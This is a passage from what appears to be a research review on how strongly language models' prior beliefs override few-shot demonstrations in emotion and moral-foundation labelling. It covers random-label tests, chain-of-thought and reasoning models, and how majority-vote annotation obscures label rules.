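| 5, random | 0.306 | 0.312 | 0.539 | +0.227 |
| 15, random | 0.302 | 0.341 | 0.585 | +0.244 |
| 25, random | 0.342 | 0.337 | 0.521 | +0.184 |
| 25, most similar to the query | 0.342 | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0.000 |

With random demonstrations, correct labels raised the model's score by 0 to 0.04. When the demonstrations resembled the query, the score rose by about 0.11 and the pull of the prior disappeared. Some of the fall in similarity to the prior is probably an artefact, because these prompts contained different texts from the random-label prompts. But the higher score against the human labels is a real gain, so the large pull for this model depends partly on using demonstrations with little relevance to the query.

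### Consistency and self-prompting

A strict Bayesian prior should not depend on how one asks about it. The study's first consistency test repeated the random-label prompts, with either new texts and new labels or the same texts and new random labels, and measured how well the answers agreed across runs.

Estimates of the prior agreed poorly across runs. For Llama 2 70B on GoEmotions, two runs of the random-label prompt with fresh texts had a micro F1 similarity of 0.44 to 0.54, depending on the number of demonstrations, compared with 0.55 to 0.59 for two ordinary few-shot runs. Keeping the texts fixed made the answers slightly more consistent overall. Chochlakis and colleagues concluded that their estimates are proxies, not true Bayesian priors, though the estimates became more consistent as models got larger.

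Their other consistency test was self-prompting. They collected a model's answers to random-label prompts, used these answers as the labels in new demonstrations, and scored the model against its earlier answers instead of the human labels. If the prior is the easiest mapping for a model to follow, this score is roughly the highest the model could reach with any mapping. GPT-3.5's score nearly doubled. For the larger models, extra demonstrations made no difference, as expected if the prompt gave them no new information.

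Chochlakis and colleagues took the higher score as a sign that language models can, in principle, be competitive at emotion recognition. That reading is generous because the test changes both the prompt and the answer key. Results in the appendix for Llama 2 70B with 15 demonstrations roughly separate the two effects. With human labels in the prompt, the model's answers scored 0.341 against the human labels and 0.532 against the prior answers used for self-prompting. With the prior answers in the prompt, they scored 0.568 against those answers. Most of the increase therefore comes from changing the answer key. This supports the claim that the labels in the prompt had little effect, but it is weak evidence of how well the model recognises emotion.

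### Other explanations for a positive pull

The few-shot and prior answers come from the same model and nearly the same prompt, so they will share patterns that are unrelated to emotion and absent from the human labels, such as how many labels the model tends to give. The few-shot answers could therefore be closer to the prior answers than to the human labels even if the demonstrations had considerable influence.

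One control compares the few-shot answers with those from another few-shot run. For Llama 2 70B with 15 demonstrations, the similarity between the two runs was 0.594, and the similarity between few-shot and prior answers was 0.585. Replacing the correct labels with random ones therefore changed the answers about as much as drawing new, correctly labelled demonstrations did. Shared habits could make both similarities high, but they don't explain why correct labels made so little difference.

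Other tasks provide another control. If shared habits were enough to produce a positive pull, it should appear everywhere. Krishna Kumar reported how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, given eight correct demonstrations, agreed with its own zero-shot answers and with the true labels. Subtracting one from the other gives a version of the pull:

| Task | Agreement with zero-shot answers | Agreement with true labels | Difference |
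|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 84.7% | 66.8% | +17.9 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 89.8% | 92.5% | −2.7 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 66.7% | 74.8% | −8.1 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 34.9% | 78.4% | −43.5 |

The difference was also negative on the study's four other tasks. Hate speech, the only task with a positive difference, is also the one on which people most obviously disagree. It has only two labels, so a positive pull doesn't require a complicated label scheme. But the comparison is rough, because it estimates the prior from zero-shot prompts, which differ more from few-shot prompts than random-label prompts do.

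Noise in the human labels could also explain the pull, including in the hate speech result. Suppose a dataset has two labels, annotators mislabel 30 percent of texts, and a model's prior agrees with the intended mapping on 80 percent. A model that learned the mapping perfectly would match the dataset's labels 70 percent of the time and its own prior 80 percent of the time. Its pull would be +10 points even though the prior had no influence on its answers.

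Demux learned from equally noisy labels and scored much higher, so the noise can't account for the language models' low scores. But Demux was trained on far more than 25 examples. Its success shows that the labels follow a pattern, though 25 examples may not be enough to convey it.

The random-label prompts also reveal how labels are distributed in the dataset. If joy appears on 40 percent of the dataset's texts, it appears on about 40 percent of the random demonstrations too. A model can learn from these demonstrations which emotions are common and how many labels a text usually gets. The pull measure counts that knowledge as part of the prior, so in this respect it understates what models learn from demonstrations.

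In *Emotion Recognition Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Diatlinko, Pavlov and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how much the mix of labels matters. They tested open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters on IEMOCAP, English dialogue performed by actors, and MELD, English dialogue from the television series *Friends*. Both datasets give each line one emotion label. Shuffling the labels among the demonstrations, which preserves the mix, lowered F1 weighted by label frequency by about 1.5 to 2.3 points. Fully random labels lowered it by about 15 to 21 points on IEMOCAP and 7 to 9 on MELD.

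Diatlinko and colleagues infer that a coherent set of labels matters more than matching each label to the right example. However, they chose the demonstrations most similar to the query. If most of these are labelled "angry", shuffling the labels still leaves mostly "angry" labels in the prompt, which hints at the right answer. Random labels remove that hint. The small drop in performance from shuffling is therefore weak evidence that models ignore which label goes with which text. The large drop from random labels shows how much label frequencies alone can help them.

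### Changing the labels on purpose

A better test would change the mapping and check whether the answers change with it, as flipped-label experiments do. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports such experiments, in which every model's performance improved with examples, including models with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters.

For emotion, the test could use two mappings, A and B, on the same texts. B might label tweets that thank someone as "trust" where A labels them "joy", and move an equal number of other tweets from "trust" to "joy" by an equally clear rule. The researcher would then look only at queries on which the mappings differ:

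effect = P(answer fits B | prompt teaches B) − P(answer fits B | prompt teaches A)

If 12 percent of answers fit B when the prompt teaches A and 40 percent do when it teaches B, the demonstrations have an effect of 28 percentage points. The model's habits are the same in both conditions, so they largely cancel out. Label frequencies are also the same, and the labels contain no annotation errors because the researcher wrote the rules. Repeating the test with more demonstrations would show whether the model can't learn the new rule or just needs more evidence. The second possibility is realistic, since when Bigelow and colleagues flipped three sentiment labels on financial texts, their model learned the reversal but needed substantially more demonstrations than it needed to adopt a persona.

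Existing work on subjective labels comes close to this design in two places. One is *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2024), which reports that one annotator of the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus tended to choose "authority" whenever a comment mentioned an authority figure. With 45 demonstrations labelled by this annotator, all six models tested did better on that label than with random-label prompts. GPT-4o mini's F1 rose from 0.228 to 0.399 and Llama 3 8B's from 0.115 to 0.276, though Llama 2 70B's rose only from 0.035 to 0.053. So models can pick up at least some of an annotator's consistent personal rule, but the evidence is thin. It covers one annotator and 100 test comments, and the scores varied widely between runs. The annotator also used "authority" more often than the others did, which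 could explain part of the gain.

The other is a test from *Humans Hallucinate Too*, in which Chochlakis and colleagues included the query among the demonstrations, with either its human label or a random one, and asked the model to classify it again. On SemEval, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B reproduced the human labels far more often than such models guess them in ordinary prompts. When the labels were random, the models' answers were still closer to the human labels, even though the prompt did not contain them. Smaller models copied both kinds of label more readily.

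These larger models clearly used the labels in the prompt, but they gave plausible labels more weight than implausible ones, as the Bayesian account predicts for a strong prior. This weighting becomes a problem when the dataset's mapping is legitimate but implausible under the model's prior.

### Does the pull grow with model size?

In the *Strong Pull* study, larger models were more tied to their priors. A follow-up, *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (Chochlakis, Maruthu Pandiyan and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern when the demonstrations included written reasoning. Llama 3 and the GPT models gave answers closer to those from randomised prompts than to the human labels, while less capable models were easier to sway. By contrast, flipped-label experiments on simpler tasks had suggested that larger models were better at overriding their priors.

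| Study | What the prompt contained | Larger models compared with smaller ones |
|---|---|---|
| Chochlakis and colleagues, *Strong Pull* | Correct emotion labels | Closer to their priors |
| Chochlakis and colleagues, *Don't Care How You Think* | Correct emotion and moral labels with reasoning | Closer to their priors |
| Chochlakis and colleagues, *Humans Hallucinate Too* | The query with a random label | Copied the random label less |
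| *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* | Flipped labels | Followed the flipped labels more |
| Kossen and colleagues | Flipped labels | Never fully adopted the flipped labels |
| Diatlinko and colleagues | Random emotion labels | Broadly similar losses at all sizes |

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Flipped labels contradict the prior in every demonstration, whereas the labels in an emotion dataset may contradict it on only a minority of texts, in ways that look like annotator error. A larger model could be better at detecting a systematic reversal and also more likely to ignore a few odd labels.

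The evidence in *Strong Pull* that the prior has a stronger pull on larger models is also weaker than the headline suggests. The two smallest models, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B, lacked the others' instruction tuning, which can itself strengthen the pull. Chochlakis and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for preference training, and OpenAI had not published GPT-3.5's size. The only clean comparison is between the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and the pull was stronger in the larger one.

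Differences in consistency complicate even that comparison. A model whose answers vary from run to run can't closely match anything, including its own prior. If larger models simply answer more consistently, their few-shot answers will be more similar to their prior, even if demonstrations influence them as much as they influence smaller models. Dividing the similarity to the prior by the similarity between repeated few-shot runs would help correct for this.

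The results of Diatlinko and colleagues suggest that the dataset can matter more than model size in determining how much demonstrations help. On IEMOCAP, demonstrations improved all 15 models, and the 1-, 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 gained 12.5, 15.6 and 17.5 points over a prompt without examples. On MELD, the same three models changed by +1.5, −9.0 and −4.0 points. Ten of the 15 models did worse on MELD with demonstrations, and the five that improved all had 7 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models would therefore seem to learn more from examples if tested only on IEMOCAP, but might seem to learn less if tested only on MELD.

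### Newer models

Published measurements of the pull appear to include no models newer than 2024. Besides the original five, they cover Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, and GPT-4o mini. Later work on emotion recognition tests newer models, but it mostly reports whether demonstrations raise scores, without using the random-label prompts needed to estimate a prior.

*Team Unibuc* (Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu, 2025), an entry in a shared task on multilabel emotion detection, reports the most encouraging results. On the English texts, which had five possible emotions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored a macro F1 of 0.69 with 6 demonstrations, 0.76 with 500 and 0.77 with 600. Qwen2.5-14B rose from 0.63 with no demonstrations to 0.70 with 6. The best BERT-style classifiers in the study scored 0.70, so Gemini beat them when given 500 or 600 demonstrations, the opposite of the result for Demux.

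This contradiction is weaker than it looks. Marchitan and colleagues kept most of each BERT-style model frozen, training only a new output network and, briefly, the last layer, so a fully trained classifier might have done better. The validation set had only 116 English texts, although the final system scored a similar 0.755 on the much larger test set. The study also had no random-label condition, so some of the gain from 600 examples could come from learning label frequencies. Still, the *Strong Pull* experiments used far fewer than 600 demonstrations. Their finding that extra examples don't help may hold only for short prompts, or only for the models of the time.

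Shu, Joshi and colleagues, in *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), used the words Reddit users chose for their own emotions as ground truth. They hid these words in the users' posts and asked 14 language models to fill them in. The data contained 251 different emotions. Without demonstrations, no model exceeded an accuracy of 0.4, whether the score required the exact word or only the same basic emotions. Performance varied with model size and model family, and demonstrations could improve it. GPT-4o, the best of the models that generate text from left to right, did about as well as three much smaller models trained to fill in hidden words.

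These results weigh against the claim that demonstrations are generally useless for emotion recognition, but the demonstrations may have either weakened the prior or only helped models apply it. Diatlinko and colleagues come closest to testing which is true on newer models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, but they used single-label datasets, chose demonstrations similar to the query, and tested no model above 14 billion parameters. No one has yet measured how strongly the prior pulls the large commercial models of 2025 and 2026 in multilabel emotion recognition.

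## Whether written reasoning frees the model from its prior

A demonstration without reasoning shows a text and a label but not the rule that connects them. For example, suppose the invented comment "Respect to the officers who stayed out all night" is labelled "authority". One annotator might use that label whenever a comment mentions an authority figure, another only when the comment endorses deferring to one. Both rules give this comment the same label, so the demonstration doesn't show which one the annotator used. A sentence of reasoning, such as "it mentions police officers", makes the first rule much more likely. In the earlier worked example, both mappings predicted the same label for 20 of the 25 demonstrations, so those 20 gave no evidence for one mapping over the other. Adding reasoning could make all 25 informative.

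Chain-of-thought prompting puts such reasoning into the prompt. Each demonstration contains a text, some reasoning and a label, and the model writes its own reasoning about the query before it answers. A simpler version only instructs the model to think step by step. Either way, the label now depends on what the model has just written:

p(y | x, S) = Σᵣ p(r | x, S) p(y | x, r, S)

Here x is the query, S the set of demonstrations, r the reasoning and y the answer. If a model writes much the same reasoning regardless of the demonstrations, the first factor hardly depends on S, and the label still reflects the prior. Chochlakis and colleagues call this default reasoning a reasoning prior.

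Early results with step-by-step prompting were modest. *Reasoning in Conversation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested it on twelve tasks, including sarcasm, dark humour and social norms. GPT-4 averaged 71.8 when it answered directly and 72.8 when told to think step by step. The average rose to 78.2 when the model first wrote a short imagined conversation about the question, so the kind of intermediate text matters. But some of the tasks, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, are barely subjective, and the prompts included no demonstrations from which the model could learn a mapping.

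### Scrambling the reasoning

In *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, Chochlakis and colleagues tested demonstrations with worked reasoning on four Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. The test data were 100 GoEmotions comments, with the seven pooled emotions, and 100 comments from the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus. Two experts independently wrote the reasoning. The main prompts had 5 or 15 demonstrations with the first expert's reasoning, and the second expert's served as a consistency check.

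To estimate the reasoning prior, the researchers broke the links between text (x), reasoning (r) and label (y) in three ways:

| Prompt | How it samples demonstrations | What still matches |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | p(x, r) p(y) | Text and reasoning |
| Random reasoning | p(x, y) p(r) | Text and label |
| Both random | p(x) p(y) p(r) | Nothing |

Correct reasoning greatly improved the smallest model on GoEmotions but barely helped the best ones. On the moral comments, it was no better than demonstrations without reasoning. GPT-4o mini got its best scores there from five such demonstrations and did worse as their number grew.

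In the weaker models, random reasoning changed the answers considerably, but random labels changed them little, about as much as switching to the other expert's reasoning did. The models may not have ignored the labels, though, since a sentence explaining why a comment is angry already implies the label "anger".

With normal prompts, the Llama 3 and GPT models gave answers closer to those from fully scrambled prompts than to the human labels. The normal answers were closer even to those from prompts with random labels and no reasoning than to the human labels. This is the same comparison as the pull measure, so noisy human labels and a model's general tendencies could explain part of the result.

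Other emotion studies also found that step-by-step prompting lowers scores. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, which asked models to fill in the emotion words that Reddit users had chosen for themselves, it significantly hurt five of seven models. Part of the decline came from formatting failures, with the three Gemma 2 models' share of valid responses falling from 99.9 to 76 percent. Formatting does not explain the result for Llama 3.1 70B, whose exact-word accuracy fell from 0.264 to 0.198. Marchitan and colleagues saw a decline in every model they tried. On financial news, *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed less with human sentiment labels when they reasoned first, and that agreement fell as their responses got longer. The added length may not have caused that drop, because models may write more about harder sentences.

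### Plausible explanations from nonsense prompts

Chochlakis and colleagues' two experts also judged whether the models' reasoning was relevant to the comment and plausible, and separately whether the labels followed from that reasoning.

| Model and prompt | Dataset | Reasoning plausible | Labels follow from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, correct | GoEmotions | 95% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini, scrambled | GoEmotions | 89% | 94% |
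| GPT-4o mini, correct | Moral foundations | 99% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini, scrambled | Moral foundations | 81% | 48% |
| Llama 3 70B, correct | GoEmotions | 90% | 98% |
| Llama 3 70B, correct | Moral foundations | 92% | 91% |

On GoEmotions, GPT-4o mini wrote plausible reasoning 95 percent of the time when given correct demonstrations and 89 percent of the time when given scrambled ones, in which nothing matched. Because a plausible explanation is only about 1.07 times as likely with correct demonstrations, it is almost no evidence of whether the model learned from its prompt.

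The 48 percent figure for moral comments is harder to interpret. The paper takes the high ratings under scrambled prompts as a sign that the model fell back on its reasoning prior. But a model that completely ignored its demonstrations would have kept its labels consistent with its reasoning, as it did with correct prompts. In the scrambled demonstrations, the labels were unrelated to the reasoning before them, and GPT-4o mini may have copied this mismatch. If so, the prompt did influence the model, though not usefully. It is unclear why the same thing didn't happen on GoEmotions.

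One rating checks the reasoning against the comment, and the other checks the label against the reasoning. Neither compares the reasoning with the dataset's mapping, so several different labels for an ambiguous comment can pass both checks. It is easy to write a sensible paragraph concluding that "Noooo not the booze" expresses disappointment, or that it's a joke and therefore neutral. The raters also noticed that models routinely missed sarcasm even when their more literal reasoning was coherent. When models disagreed with the dataset in Marchitan and colleagues' study, their reasoning often supported another plausible reading of the text.

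Experts can't reliably pick out the mistakes either. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, three emotion experts reviewed 213 posts on which GPT-4o's emotion word clearly differed from the post author's. They saw both words without being told which was which, and by majority vote they preferred the model's word 97 times and the author's 89.

Scoring the reasoning also doesn't help to find the better answer. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (*BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025) had the reasoning model Qwen3-32B predict how annotators would split on tasks such as irony detection. They drew ten answers per text, had a language model grade every reasoning step, and kept the answer with the best grades. When Qwen3-32B graded its own reasoning, the average error on irony was 0.26, the same as taking a single answer. With a DeepSeek model as the grader, the error was higher. Always choosing the best of the ten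 would have cut the error to 0.11, so good answers were available, but the reasoning grades didn't identify them.

A model can also reach the same label as people for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave people and models 500 short moral scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority on 88 to 89 percent of them. One scenario asks whether a driver should pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." All the human annotators and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the toll, while every model called it morally wrong.

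In cases of everyday wrongdoing, the three commercial models' choices of moral principle overlapped far more with one another (Jaccard 0.69) than people's did with other people's (0.42). Overlap between human and model choices was lowest, at 0.35, a figure that also includes the open models. A shared reasoning prior would produce roughly this pattern, though Machidon and colleagues caution that a stated reason is not evidence of what caused the answer.

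### Reasons written after the fact

The largest weakness of the scrambling experiment is that its "correct" reasoning may not have stated the mapping. The experts wrote it afterwards, for labels that other people had given. An expert asked to justify "neutral" on the booze comment might write that the tone is playful, when the raters had been told to choose neutral if they weren't certain of any emotion. A model that learned from this explanation would learn the wrong rule. If the label was a mistake, or came from combining several people's answers, there may be no single line of reasoning to recover.

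The samples were also small. A score near 50 percent on 100 texts has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. No prompt had more than 15 reasoned demonstrations. The results are good evidence that this reasoning, in this quantity, didn't free the larger models from their priors, but much weaker evidence that no reasoning could.

A better test would have annotators record their reasons while they label, which is slow and expensive. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried a cheaper substitute on tasks such as rating short stories. They had a reasoning model write several explanations for each text and kept one that ended in the human's label. Fine-tuning models on these explanations, or using them to rewrite the codebook, improved agreement with people. The researchers acknowledge that reaching the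 human's label makes an explanation more likely to resemble the annotator's thinking but doesn't guarantee it.

### Models trained to reason at length

None of the six models in the scrambling experiment was a reasoning model in the current sense. Reasoning models write long reasoning by default, usually after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Users can turn this "thinking" on or off in many of these models, which allows a cleaner comparison of the same model with and without it.

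The best evidence in favour of reasoning models comes from *Task Complexity Matters* (Huang and Wang, 2026), which tested seven of them on single-label GoEmotions comments, using all 27 emotions. Reasoning raised F1 (weighted by label frequency) in 12 of 14 comparisons, by as much as 16 points. On five-level product ratings, it did not help in 8 of 14 comparisons.

But the benefit was there before the models saw any examples. The table gives each model's score without demonstrations, followed by its best score with up to 50:

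| Model | Thinking off | Gain | Thinking on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32.2 → 32.2 | 0.0 | 26.1 → 28.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 37.5 → 42.8 | 5.3 | 38.7 → 43.4 | 4.7 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 28.9 → 37.3 | 8.4 | 31.6 → 39.4 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.8 → 41.0 | 5.2 | 38.4 → 44.0 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 36.1 → 40.3 | 4.2 | 42.6 → 47.0 | 4.4 |
| Magistral 24B | 22.0 → 35.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 → 43.7 | 5.7 |
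| Qwen3 32B | 34.7 → 39.8 | 5.1 | 41.6 → 45.9 | 4.3 |

Demonstrations added an average of 5.9 points with thinking off and 5.0 with it on. Thinking evidently helped the models apply what they already knew about emotions, perhaps by making them compare similar ones such as annoyance and anger, but it didn't help them learn more from the examples. But these demonstrations contained no reasoning, so the experiment can't show how a thinking model would use a good explanation of the mapping.

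Results from images are similar. In Wang and colleagues' work on altered pictures, such as three-legged peacocks, thinking did not consistently improve how much models learned from demonstrations. In *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026), thinking helped GPT-5 more with diagnosing the cause of an emotion than with recognising the emotion.

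In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) had models predict what share of annotators would apply a label, because a majority label hides disagreement. They compared DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base, from 8 to 671 billion parameters. On texts where annotators were closely split, the reasoning models won only 18 percent of comparisons. Longer reasoning rarely helped them, though chain-of-thought prompting usually improved the chat models.

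Averaging their results for the three GoEmotions tasks (whether a comment expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion) gives these errors on the contested texts, where lower is better:

| | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, direct answer | 0.265 | 0.231 |
| Chat model, chain of thought | 0.216 | 0.234 |
| Reasoning model | 0.256 | 0.268 |

Adding examples to the prompt helped only the models that answered directly, and with five examples, chain of thought no longer had an advantage. The choice of examples may partly explain this, since four of the five were texts that annotators agreed on, and such texts are a poor guide to those that annotators disagree on. A small classifier fine-tuned on thousands of human labels had an error of 0.146, far below any of these averages.

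Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases in which DeepSeek's reasoning and chat models disagreed. In 85 percent of them, the reasoning model's answer was based on the assumption that everyone would apply the annotation guidelines in the same way, while the chat model's answer took people's different backgrounds into account. The researchers suspect that training on problems with one right answer caused the difference.

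Thinking may change a model's stated reasons more than its verdicts. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) turned on thinking mode in five recent models. The yes-or-no verdict changed in 1 to 9 percent of 100 moral scenarios, and the ethical framework the model named changed in 9 to 19 percent. Much of this could be chance, because repeated runs in the same mode differed by similar amounts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also reasoned only briefly, averaging 33 tokens.

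*LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, by Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), comes closest to the original finding about model size. The tasks were four yes-or-no questions from Netflix, such as whether a response is sensitive. Mistral 7B did better on all four when it reasoned. A leading commercial model did slightly worse on three, though the differences in single answers were under 0.02 macro F1.

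The same study shows that reasoning can change a model's labels substantially. When the commercial model was told to reason as each of 1,500 invented people, its macro F1 on one task ranged from 0.416 to 0.792. This range overstates the typical effect because it compares the best and worst of 1,500 attempts. Still, reasoning as someone else changed the answers substantially, which the experts' worked reasoning did not do for the larger models on emotion and morality.

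## Why complex and disputed label schemes are hard to teach by example

Emotion and moral labels would be hard to teach by example even to a model with no prior. A prompt holds few examples compared with the number of possible answers, and its labels often combine the judgements of people who followed different rules. Language models also generate multiple labels in a peculiar way. These problems make a model more likely to fall back on its prior, but they can also lower scores independently of it.

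### The number of possible answers

If a text can carry any combination of C labels, there are 2ᶜ possible answers:

| Scheme | Labels | Possible label sets | Most that 25 demonstrations can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions, pooled | 7 | 128 | 20% |
| SemEval | 11 | 2,048 | 1.2% |
| GoEmotions, full | 27 | 134,217,728 | 0.00002% |

These counts overstate the difficulty, because most combinations never occur. With at most two labels per text, 27 emotions allow only 379 answers. A model also doesn't need to see every combination if it can learn a separate rule for each label. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) distinguishes between treating a multilabel task as one yes-or-no question per label and treating it as a single choice among sets of labels. When the task is treated as yes-or-no questions, 25 demonstrations provide 25 examples for every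 label.

Rare labels are hard to teach by example because almost no randomly chosen examples have them. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) used the 36,308 GoEmotions training comments that have exactly one label. Of these, 12,823 are labeled neutral, 85 nervousness and 39 grief. A random draw of 25 would contain about nine neutral comments and almost certainly none labeled grief. It would take about 645 random examples to have an even chance of including a comment labeled grief. Without one, the model has only the ordinary meaning of the word "grief" to rely on, which is part of its prior.

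Common labels are also hard to teach by example, because few examples show where a label's boundary lies. Suppose a dataset's rule for "anger" differs from the model's own on 2 percent of texts. A prompt with 25 random demonstrations then has a 60 percent chance of containing none of those texts, so that every label in it agrees with the prior. The prompt would need about 150 demonstrations to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

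Errors also add up as the number of labels grows. If a model gets each yes-or-no decision right 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it labels 70 percent of texts entirely correctly in a scheme with 7 labels, 57 percent with 11 and 25 percent with 27. Jaccard and F1 reduce this effect by giving partial credit.

Iyer and colleagues asked seven open models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, to label comments without demonstrations. Qwen2.5-7B's macro F1 was 0.289 with 28 labels, 0.366 with 7 and 0.409 with 4 broad sentiment classes. But when the researchers converted the models' 28-label answers into the four classes, five of the six larger models scored at least as well as when asked directly about sentiment. Much of the apparent benefit of a shorter list therefore comes from the scoring, because confusing similar emotions such as fear and nervousness no longer counts as an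 error.

*LongICLBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested learning from examples on tasks with 28 to 174 labels, using one to five demonstrations per label. With five per label, GPT-4 Turbo scored 84.4 on 77 types of request from bank customers, 57.7 on 36 relationships between people and things in television dialogue, and 0.5 on 174 discourse markers, which are words such as "however" that connect two sentences. A trained classifier scored 87.4 on the discourse markers. The models are old, and the harder tasks also had longer prompts. But the 36 relationships were harder to learn than the 77 banking requests, so the number of labels can't be the main difficulty. As with emotions, several discourse markers may fit the same text.

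*When does In-context Learning Fall Short and Why* (2023) examined 18 tasks with long specifications that take an ordinary person several hours to master. Prompted models mostly scored less than half as well as the best systems, partly because they understood the label scheme differently from people. Fine-tuned models did decently, which suggests that the problem was how the models received the rules, not an inability to apply them. The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus is a similar case, since its annotators received training before labelling.

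Adding more demonstrations to the prompt can help. Gemini 2.0 Flash kept improving up to several hundred demonstrations on Marchitan and colleagues' task, which had only five emotions and so 32 possible answers. If 500 examples can help with a scheme that small, 25 are unlikely to be enough for one with 11 or 27 emotions.

### A majority label that follows nobody's rule

More demonstrations help only if their labels follow some rule that a model can find. Majority voting can hide the rule even when every annotator is perfectly consistent. Suppose three annotators use the label "authority" as follows:

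- A marks comments that mention someone in charge.
- B marks comments about keeping or breaking rules.
- C marks comments that express respect.

Here is how they would label six invented comments:

| Comment | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The mayor opened a new park." | yes | no | no | no |
| "Read the rules before you play." | no | yes | no | no |
| "I really admire my neighbour." | no | no | yes | no |
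| "The mayor parked on a double yellow line." | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "Respect to the officers who stayed out all night." | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "I admire players who never cheat." | no | yes | yes | yes |

The majority label disagrees with each annotator on two of the six comments. In the last column, the comment about a mayor opening a park is labeled as unrelated to authority, and the one about players who never cheat is labeled as related to it. The rule "at least two of the three features" fits the majority labels, but nobody applied it. A model would have to identify all three features to learn it.

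The problem gets worse when the annotators change. If a fourth person who shares A's rule replaces C, A's rule decides every majority vote. The park comment gains the label and the comment about players loses it, although no text and no annotator's rule has changed. Panels change constantly in large datasets. GoEmotions used 82 raters, so neighbouring demonstrations in a prompt can come from entirely different panels.

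Chochlakis and colleagues give a similar example in *Aggregation Artifacts*. If political affiliation determines the labels and annotators receive comments at random, some comments will have mostly Democratic annotators and others mostly Republican ones. The majority labels then switch between two viewpoints, and nothing in the prompt shows which one a given label reflects.

Even a small group of annotators who use a different rule can make labels noisy. If 30 percent of annotators use a broad rule and the rest a narrow one, a random panel of three will have a majority using the broad rule about 22 percent of the time. Identical comments would then receive different labels. As the worked odds with noisy labels showed, a model that accounts for such noise should stay close to its prior.

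Voting on each label separately can also produce a set of labels that nobody chose. If one annotator picks anger, another sadness and another fear, no emotion gets two votes, so the comment ends up with no emotion label even though every annotator chose one. Chochlakis and colleagues report that such mismatches were rare in their prompts, and they consider changes in the annotator panel more important.

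### Majority labels compared with one person's labels

Chochlakis and colleagues tested whether majority voting weakens the effect of demonstrations by keeping the texts and their order fixed and changing only the labels, which came from one annotator, another annotator, or the majority. Each prompt had 45 demonstrations, and the researchers scored the answers against labels from the same source as those in the prompt. They used two Llama 2 models, two Llama 3 models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. Only five annotators from the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus and six from GoEmotions had labelled enough of the same texts to be included.

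The models usually reproduced an individual annotator's labels better than the majority's. The majority label ranked on average at the 22nd percentile among the sources of labels for few-shot performance.

The ranks listed in the paper reproduce that figure only if last place counts as 0 and first place as about 85, so a source ranked at random would average about 42, not 50. Most of the effect comes from one dataset, the moral comments, where the majority label's average rank was 5.3 out of 6 and chance would give 3.5. On GoEmotions, its average rank was 4.7 out of 7, where chance would give 4.

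The paper's explanation is that contradictory labels make models treat the whole mapping as noise. If so, the models should have gained unusually little from majority labels compared with random-label prompts. Their gain ranked at the 39th percentile, which is close to chance. Chochlakis and colleagues note that sources far from the prior usually gained more, so an average gain is slightly lower than expected for the majority label. But the majority label's low score seems to be due at least as much to its low initial similarity to the models' priors, which ranked at only the 33rd percentile.

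Annotators who often disagreed with the majority tended to be closer to the models' priors. Agreement with the majority correlated negatively with closeness to the prior in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset and positively in 4, but only two of the negative correlations and one of the positive ones were statistically significant. The models also tended to perform better and improve more on these annotators' labels. Of the 24 correlations between agreement with the majority and performance or improvement, 17 were negative, six of them significantly, and one was significantly positive. When the demonstrations included written reasoning, some correlations were positive and others negative.

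Chochlakis and colleagues suggest that models may combine evidence more appropriately during training than a simple vote does. The evidence for this is weak because each correlation is based on five or six people, and the analysis treats three runs per person as separate data points and doesn't correct for the number of tests.

Label frequency could explain some of the pattern without any inconsistency. If an annotator applies a label to a share p of texts, and a model applies it to a share q independently of the annotator, the expected F1 is roughly 2pq / (p + q). With q at 20 percent, the expected F1 is 0.20 for an annotator who uses the label on 20 percent of texts, but 0.08 for one who uses it on 5 percent. Majority voting removes labels that only one person gave, so it tends to make labels rarer, which alone can lower F1.

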